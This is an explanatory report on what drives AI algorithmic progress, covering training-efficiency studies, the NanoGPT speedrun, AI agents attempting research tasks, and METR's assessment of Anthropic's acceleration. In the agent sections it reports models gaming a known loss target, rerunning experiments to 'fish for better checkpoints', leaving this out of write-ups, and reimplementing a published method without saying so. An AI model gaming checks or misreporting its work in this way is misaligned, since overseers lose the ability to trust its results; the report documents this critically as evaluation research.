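The team classified advances mostly by reading the literature. They followed successive models in families such as GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek, assuming that the training data changed little between generations. They considered a technique probably compute-independent if it appeared in models of every size, and probably compute-dependent if it appeared only in the largest. They then tested five of their seven techniques in two small models based on GPT-2. Three names in the table refer to attention, which a Transformer uses to relate each token to the others. A gain below 1× means the technique made training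 less efficient.

| Technique | Class | Training gain from the literature | Tested gain, 50M parameters | Tested gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
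| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Rotary, normalisation and FlashAttention combined | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

(Multi-query attention and FlashAttention are on the list because they save memory or time, which a count of training operations doesn't capture.)

These tests support the classification only weakly. Both compute-dependent techniques harmed the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger one, so the team never reached a scale at which either helped. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also depended on scale, falling from 3.48× to 1.80× when the model roughly doubled in size. Some of that decline may be due to short training, since Sanderson and colleagues stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full model needs. Still, Josephson's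 figure of 3.5× for the gain available without more compute comes from the smaller model.

He also suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, that share is between 85% and 90%, based on the literature figures in the table. This is close to the result of Gundlach and colleagues, though the Transformer dominates both calculations.

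Josephson argues that the speed of any software intelligence explosion depends on how easily AI systems can find more compute-dependent advances. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. They disagree about how much compute is needed to discover an invention, which is a separate question from how much the invention helps on a fixed stock of chips.

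### Better data

The experiments so far kept the training data the same, so they can't show what better data contributed. Epoch AI gives a reason to think better data contributed a lot. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and progress of 10× a year would make the later model nearly a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

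Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data accounts for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers practically identical to Meta's Llama 2 in design and training setup, yet far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble benchmark tasks. Llama 2 probably retains more obscure web content, but benchmarks don't test for it. Millidge admits that he has little hard evidence. He proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, to see whether changing the design or the data makes the bigger difference.

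Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth 12×, while the same change in recipe was worth 3.7×.

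The two gains can't simply be multiplied. Their product is 44× (12 × 3.7), but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. That annual rate is useful here because it describes progress at constant compute. It is well below the usual estimates from observational data and well above the 12% a year left over from *On the Origin*.

Scale could change the result in either direction. Patel and Han note that many improvements to model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down, which no small experiment would show. Data improvements may matter less in large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models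 did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough.

Unlike the Transformer's advantage, which grew with compute, a filter's advantage can shrink as compute grows, until the filter becomes a handicap. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that filtering would start to hurt at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is far beyond any training run so far, so filtering should still help today's developers. But the best filter changes well before that point. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that at 10²³ FLOP a developer should keep the top 10% of one web dataset and the top 30% of another, while much smaller runs do best with the top 3%. The 12× gain that Patel and Han measured with small models is therefore probably too high for the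 frontier, at least for gains from filtering.

The data and scale explanations are compatible, partly because the studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on ordinary web text. Adding thousands of exam-style questions to the training data might barely affect that loss but raise benchmark scores a lot. One of the paper's coauthors made a similar point in a LessWrong discussion titled *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, adding that the team doesn't claim that data accounts for the gain they couldn't explain. Steeper curves may well explain most of the fall in loss up to 2023, while data may explain more of the recent rise in benchmark scores. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if the gains come from old inventions becoming more valuable at larger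 scale.

### Distillation and the frontier

Some of the better data consists of a stronger model's outputs. Analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so they overstate the gains from training on its outputs (distillation).

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the smaller "student" models, based on Qwen2.5, that DeepSeek trained using its R1 model. To reach a given score, the students needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. The essay predicts a saving of only several-fold across a broad range of abilities. All of the students scored below R1. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, while students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%.

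The saving from distillation disappears as the student approaches the teacher's level. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, for any given teacher, ordinary training produces a better student than distillation once the student has enough compute or data. Distillation can therefore speed up the catch-up that Scher measured, but the leading company has no better model to distill.

The company's one alternative is to let its best model think for longer than usual and train the next model on the results. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counts this as a form of distillation too. If the company can check the answers and keep only the good ones, the new model could surpass the old one at the same size. This takes a lot of inference compute, which comes from the same fixed pool of chips.

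Distillation can't fully explain the fast trends. Epoch AI points out that some of the studies found very rapid progress despite attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### What automated researchers might find

All of this describes what human researchers found and published. AI systems that took over the work might find many small scale-independent gains that people missed, or a new design that steepens the curve again. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho can't rule this out but thinks it is probably hard, since otherwise people would have found them already. That argument is weaker for unpublished work. Josephson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and very occasionally of about 10×. Byrnes suspects that some of these only restore efficiency lost in moving to more or newer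 chips, in which case they would add little once the chips stopped changing.

Data may offer an easier route. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. These tasks take place in environments, which can be as elaborate as a working copy of a shopping website. Building better environments is largely programming, and Ho accepts that this might be enough to drive a software intelligence explosion without larger training runs. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements to pre-training data look like ones automated researchers could find just by testing datasets against each other.

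Millidge is more pessimistic about the same facts. If companies must pay doctors and other experts to write out examples for every skill, then progress is slow and expensive, and the models still lack a general ability to learn. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that the models already generalise to some tasks they weren't trained on, and that finding missing skills and building training environments for them is becoming automated. The disagreement depends on how far training on one skill improves others. If it improves them very little, automated researchers would have to build environments for almost everything, and for many skills they would need human experts to judge the results. Curation is also limited, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are different selections from Common Crawl, and nobody can keep selecting better subsets of the same text forever.

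Forethought adds that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of invention worthwhile, a freeze at 10²⁷ FLOP or more might leave researchers with a stock of ideas that earlier generations could not have noticed. The slow progress measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to what they could find. This possibility adds uncertainty, but there is no evidence yet that such a stock exists.

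### Observations that would separate the explanations

The cheapest useful experiment would be to train LSTMs at larger scale. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need around 10²⁰ FLOP, a small run by current standards, to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁸. If careful tuning brought the requirement down to 10¹⁹, the Transformer's projected advantage at the frontier would be much smaller, and researchers would have to look again for the source of the measured gains.

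Repeating Patel and Han's swaps with a hundred or a thousand times as much compute would show which gains grow with scale. If the 12× from data fell and the 3.7× from model design rose, past progress would have depended more on growing compute than their small-model results suggest. If the data gain held steady, progress on fixed chips would look more feasible. The scoring should include tasks that no developer trains for, because data aimed at benchmarks ought to help much less on those tasks, whereas a better learning method should help on them as well as on benchmarks.

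Industry trends could help too. If the gains come mainly from old inventions that grow more valuable with scale, measured software progress should slow whenever training compute grows more slowly, and companies with flat compute should stall. If they come mainly from better data, there should be no such link. The most informative case would be a leading company that had no stronger model to copy and kept its total training compute, including compute for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, constant for a year. Any improvement in its models would then have to come from software that works at a fixed scale.

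## What do tests with fixed hardware and a fixed target show?

Leading AI companies keep adding chips, so none has yet had a year of progress on constant compute. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to this test. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight identical chips. They have cut the record time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half. Because the chips are always the same, the entire reduction comes from software.

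### How the contest works

The speedrun grew out of Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the rules, which require entrants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. That loss corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from about 27 equally likely ones.

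Entrants can change the model's design, the optimiser, the low-level code and the number of tokens processed at once, but not the text itself. Because results vary from run to run, they have to repeat the training enough times to show that the average loss meets the target.

By early 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's. That 14-fold reduction is nearly as large as the 15-fold reduction in time, so most of the speedup came from training on fewer tokens and little from processing them faster.

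The contest still differs from a world without new chips. Its data rule excludes what may be the largest source of recent gains in benchmark scores. The rules also limit chips only for the final run, so entrants can use as many as they like for experiments. A company with a fixed stock would have to divide its chips between experiments and final runs. Because the target is fixed, the record run gets shorter as the software improves. The speedrun therefore measures how little compute people need to reach an old capability (the catch-up that Scher measured), not how far they could lower the loss if they used all 45 minutes.

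### Has progress slowed?

METR counts 82 records up to April 2026, which together made training 33 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, almost four-fifths of that gain came in the first eight months. The table converts the dated records into yearly rates. Its last entry is 77.34 seconds, a time set by an AI system from the company Recursive and reported by Wang (2026) in June.

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain | Yearly rate |
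|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 2.9 min | 15× | about 60× |
| February to July 2025 | about 3 min throughout | almost none | about 1× |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | about 3 min to 77 s | 2.3× | about 2.5× |

The early rate mostly reflects a weak starting point. Karpathy's baseline lacked several techniques that researchers had already published, and the first entrants only had to add them. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a newer contest where the same thing happened. Entrants train a model that makes predictions from tables, and they cut the training time from 74 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold gain.

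Estimates over a longer period are steadier. Gundlach estimates about 1.6× a year since the original GPT-2 in 2019, and METR cites a similar estimate by Whitfill. Both are close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, though that figure includes gains from better data.

The NanoGPT speedrun record kept falling after it seemed to have reached a ceiling in mid-2025. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* admits to having thought the contest was saturated after the first 15-fold gain. Contributors then found sixteen more changes, each saving between half a second and four seconds, and by October the record was down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. A ceiling estimated from the graph that June would have been wrong by a factor of at least 2.3.

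Even a permanent slowdown would be hard to interpret. There must be some minimum amount of training that gets a model of this size to this loss on this text, and the record will approach it sooner or later. But that minimum applies to one small task, so we couldn't infer from it how much room for improvement is left in training a much larger model or in training on other data.

### Borrowed and invented ideas

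In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records by where each idea came from and how obvious it was. Techniques taken directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work gave a further speedup of 3.0×, and ideas that originated in the contest gave another 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention (an optimiser called Muon), compared with a third of the later ones.

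Many of the useful ideas were fairly simple. METR rated each record on a scale from shallow to breakthrough, and the shallow and moderate records account for about 21× of the 31× total at the time. One entrant saved 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention. Entrants also kept finding deeper ideas, including a new form of attention in record 58.

The entrants could borrow from outside research, but the leading company in a software intelligence explosion would have few others to copy. The 1.6× from inventions may therefore be the more relevant figure, and over 22 months it comes to only about 1.3× a year. That rate is probably too pessimistic, since entrants had little reason to invent anything when borrowing was so easy.

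Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent and a person together. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. *Aster* (2026) gives the sizes of three of them, which range from 0.9% to 1.6%. The fourth came from an agent that noticed the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR points out that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. No one outside the teams knows how many attempts failed first or how much guidance people gave. Recursive's record in June was a 3% improvement, larger than any of the three in *Aster*.

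### What does another one percent cost?

In July 2026 METR tried to estimate how much work each gain took, which the record times alone don't show. It first interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per percent. METR also had a language model read the code for every record and estimate the work, then multiplied its estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews. Since the 19th record, each 1% speed-up has taken about 16 hours of work by this estimate, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

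If good ideas were running out, this price would rise. METR describes the relationship with a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*⁻ᵝ

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *R* is the research effort at a given moment, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2ᵝ times as much effort. If β is 0, the effort required stays the same. If β is 1, it doubles each time *A* doubles, which is the borderline case in Forethought's toy model. If β is above 1, the loop slows down.

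METR found that the price barely changed while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. That implies a β near 0, which would be very favourable to a software intelligence explosion.

The estimate is uncertain, though, because the language model was given only the code that worked, while the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. It estimated about 7 hours for a record that had taken 40. METR also left out some 500 hours that one interviewee spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, which is a lot compared with its total of 1,650 hours for all 82 records. Both contributors felt that the remaining ideas were harder to find, but that better tools and intuition had made up for this. METR doubts that the labor needed for each improvement would stay constant over a wider range.

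The cost of a 1% speed-up rose over the contest. It was only about $200 before the 19th record and later more than twelve times as high, largely because entrants had used up the ideas they could borrow from elsewhere. METR's count doesn't include the work of the people who first developed those ideas.

This omission makes it impossible to calculate the returns to research effort, *r*, from the contest. By METR's figures, cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 at record 19 to $250,000 in April 2026. That is 2.3 doublings of effort for 1.2 doublings of speed, so *r* would be about 0.5 and the loop would slow down. But if the imported ideas had taken 2,000 hours of outside research, worth $300,000, adding that to both totals would raise *r* to about 1.9, and the loop would accelerate.

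### The expenditure horizon

METR then used the human price to rate AI agents. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, which has been true so far.

METR started six models from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments, with 32 chips available for up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs, so their horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, and it made training about 1% faster. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300, with a gain of about 1.5%.

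The dollar figures depend heavily on how much it costs people to achieve a 1% speed-up. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contrast between the older and newer models is more reliable than any of these amounts.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the two best models' changes. He thought he could accept changes that accounted for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent knew the exact target. One froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target of 3.28.

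The agents made only small gains, although larger ones were possible. By June other entrants had cut the record from 85.56 seconds to 77.34, or nearly 10%.

### Why other agent tests disagree

Other tests on the speedrun seem to contradict each other. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, found that coding agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the best agent closed 81.7% of the gap between a baseline and the human record. Agents had beaten the human record in an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

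| Test | Aim | Access to human work | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NanoGPT-Bench* | Match five months of human progress | No internet | 8 H100s for 2.7 days | 9.3% recovered |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Fewer training steps | Current public submissions | About 14,000 H200-hours in total | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 |
| METR, July 2026 | Less training time, from record 78 | No sign that models knew later records | Up to $10,000 | Up to about 1.5% faster |
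| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Fewer training steps, from 3,290 | No internet | 8 H200s for up to 8.7 days | 2,726 steps, against a human record of 2,600 |

Much of the difference between the results comes from the choice of model. In the same test, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap, Claude Opus 5 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%. GPT-5.5's score is close to the *NanoGPT-Bench* result. Time also mattered, as Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after its first day.

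The percentages also have different denominators. Prime Intellect's agents began with a tuned but fairly ordinary setup that left many known improvements available, while METR's agents began after 77 records had used up most of those improvements. In absolute terms, Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%.

Prime Intellect also used a separate track of the contest, in which entrants change little besides the optimiser and its settings, and whoever needs the fewest steps wins, regardless of time. A method that needs fewer steps but more arithmetic in each one can win without saving any compute, so the 81.7% isn't really a measure of progress on fixed hardware. It is also the best of several attempts, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the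 gap.

A more basic objection is that the agents were copying. In the May experiment they could read other people's submissions, and the winning agent based its record on Contra-Muon, a method it had found in one of them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. METR had a related problem when it started some agents from record 12. Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one from a later record, so METR dropped those runs from its main results.

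Prime Intellect cut off internet access in its August runs, which removed the most direct way to copy, but models could still use what they remembered from training. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models tried similar ideas, and the best models stood out for how carefully they ran their experiments. They repeated experiments that had borderline results, dropped changes that had stopped helping, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the setup had changed.

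That is still a large improvement in about a year. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), models such as R1 and o3-mini struggled to reproduce each speedrun record from the one before it, even with a detailed explanation of the code changes. In 2026, Fable 5 also beat the best known time in a similar image recognition contest, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. So current agents are good at finding and combining known improvements, which is also how people made most of the speedrun's gains.

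### Can models invent a new training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based the test on a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong older method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, test them and write up the results.

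GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Automated research would be much less useful if people had to check every result for problems like this.

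Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty, since two of these models still had trouble implementing it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing the method after several failed experiments.

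The test sets a high bar because it compares the models with SDPO, a published success, and leaves out the unseen human projects that used similar compute and found nothing. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. One paper is a small sample, though Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with others. The low scores show that these two models couldn't reliably invent a good method on demand. They aren't evidence that few good methods remain, since at least one, SDPO, was available to find.

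### Would the gains carry over to frontier training?

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a record speedrun uses less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a frontier model takes at least ten million times as much. Some of the tricks that speed up a tiny model will do nothing for a large one, and methods that help only at large scale won't show up in the contest. The maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were less useful for other models. The contest's organisers expect that some of the changes made by people, such as a cap on the model's raw output scores, won't work at larger scale.

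Other gains have carried over. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. In October 2024 the organisers scaled the speedrun's methods up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This was a 2.5× saving, against about 3.5× in the main contest at the time. Karpathy has since used many of the speedrun's improvements in nanochat, his project for training small language models, which can now train a model that beats the original GPT-2 for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

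These examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of speedrun ideas that failed at larger scale. The obvious way to find out how many fail is to run a bigger contest. Prime Intellect suggests scaling up the speedruns but warns that this would take a lot of compute. At the price Karpathy pays for chips, a 77-second run costs about 50 cents. With a hundred times as much compute per run, the roughly 10,000 runs in Prime Intellect's May experiment would cost about half a million dollars, and the models would still be tiny by frontier standards.

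## Is capability rising faster than added compute explains?

The NanoGPT speedrun holds the hardware fixed, but its models are tiny. Benchmark scores cover frontier models, but developers kept adding chips while the scores rose. Analysts therefore estimate how much the extra compute alone would have raised the scores and attribute the rest to software. By this method, software accounts for a little under half of the growth up to 2025 in METR's time horizon, a widely used measure. Progress has since sped up, and at Anthropic the pace seems to have roughly doubled in a year. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. AI's help with research probably explains a good part of it, but outsiders can't check how much.

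### What the time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. METR times human experts on a set of tasks and uses their times to measure difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three benchmarks because no single one was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest tasks are 66 fragments of a software developer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

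METR fits a curve to each AI model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes and the doubling time at 218 days, or growth of 3.2× a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated recent trend became much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts current growth at about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024.

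### Subtracting the compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the two contributions with a simple relationship:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the software. The growth rates are again continuous, so 3× a year is 1.1. The elasticity γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Anyone who knows γ, the growth of the horizon and the growth of compute can solve for the growth of software:

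growth of *A* = (growth of *Y*)/γ − growth of *C*

The horizon and compute figures come from METR and Epoch AI. To estimate γ, the team compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, much as the Rosetta Stone paper did for the ECI. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from ordinary benchmarks. They also corrected for the fact that the larger Llama models got no more training data than the smaller ones. A single slope then fitted all 30 data points well, over about four orders of magnitude of compute, giving a γ of about 0.45. At that value, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%.

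By this method, software improved at a rate of 1.27, or 3.5× a year. The paper cites training compute growth of 4× to 5× a year. At the midpoint of that range, the growth divides up as follows.

| | Yearly growth | Continuous rate | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 1.50 | 2.0× |
| Software | 3.5× | 1.27 | 1.8× |
| Both together | 16× | 2.77 | 3.5× |

Software's share is 1.27 out of 2.77, or about 46%. The total is close to the 3.3× a year that a seven-month doubling time implies.

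The 95% interval for software progress runs from 1.9× to 37× a year, which would put software's share between 31% and 71% if compute growth were the same. These estimates depend heavily on γ. With the same data, a γ of 0.35 would imply software progress of 8× a year and a share of 58%, while a γ of 0.6 would imply 1.8× a year and 28%. Two families of older open models are thin evidence for γ, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying their estimate to other models.

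The calculation also subtracts only training compute, so any gain from longer reasoning counts as software progress, even though reasoning takes chips too.

The 46% share of the trend cannot be assumed to continue if compute stops growing, because researchers improve software by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments has been growing too. In the paper's main model, experiment compute is the only input to software research, so in the long run software can improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon, and stopping it would eventually stop both software progress and the growth of the horizon. That model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as its authors say. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth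 of the horizon by about 45%. Neither version allows for AI systems supplying the extra research labour, which would make the result very different.

### The speed-up of 2024

An average over six years can hide a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

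For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It checked how well each curve predicted scores over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Testing on unseen data matters because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the tests can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

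WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much lately. WeirdML data also covers only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

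The size of the acceleration depends on the scale too. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, while that of the time horizon rose by only 40%, in October 2024. Saying that the rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled assumes that a point near the top of the index is worth as much as a point further down. The time horizon, which accelerated less, has a more natural unit.

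None of these tests controls for added compute. Within the same few months, developers started using far more reinforcement learning and models began to reason at length before answering, which raised inference compute. Part of the faster trend may therefore come from moving compute into a stage of training that had received little. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total.

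A trend can speed up even when nothing underlying it has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic at about 10×, and the total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A trend based on the best model from any company could speed up in the same way when a developer that improves faster takes the lead.

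### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's index, the AECI, avoids that problem because it follows a single company. It combines public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the ECI's. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen in a nearly straight line until April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the line. Gaining those extra points at the earlier pace would have taken about five months.

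The system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, shows that the measured acceleration depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

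Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that those it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The AI models available during that work were from an earlier, weaker generation. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check this conclusion, but a company that wanted to impress people with its AI had little reason to play down the AI's role.

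Other explanations were possible. Mythos Preview may have come from an unusually large training run. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that it used about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be roughly on the industry's trend but could still have been a jump for Anthropic. The timing of releases also affects a slope determined by two months of data. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days later, and it scored only one point above the old line. That was a weak test, because Opus 4.7 wasn't meant to be the company's most capable model, but in April it was reasonable to think Mythos Preview was an outlier.

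The scores would have looked the same whether the cause was a human discovery, a bigger training run or faster research by AI. Distinguishing these causes requires other evidence, such as interviews or records of training compute, and METR obtained some of it later in the year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to rise a great deal.

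The report quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* drew on unusually broad access to Anthropic. According to the post, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

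METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7, which excluded the newest models, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

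METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

| Measure | When the faster period begins | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
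|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model from any company | April 2024 | 1.9× |
| Time horizon, best model from any company | October 2024 | 1.4× |
| AECI, Mythos Preview system card | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | 1.9× or 4.3× |
| AECI, METR | October 2025 | 1.9× (1.5–2.8×) |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | October 2025 | about 2× (1.3–3×) |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but according to METR, that growth didn't speed up, so it can't explain why progress did.

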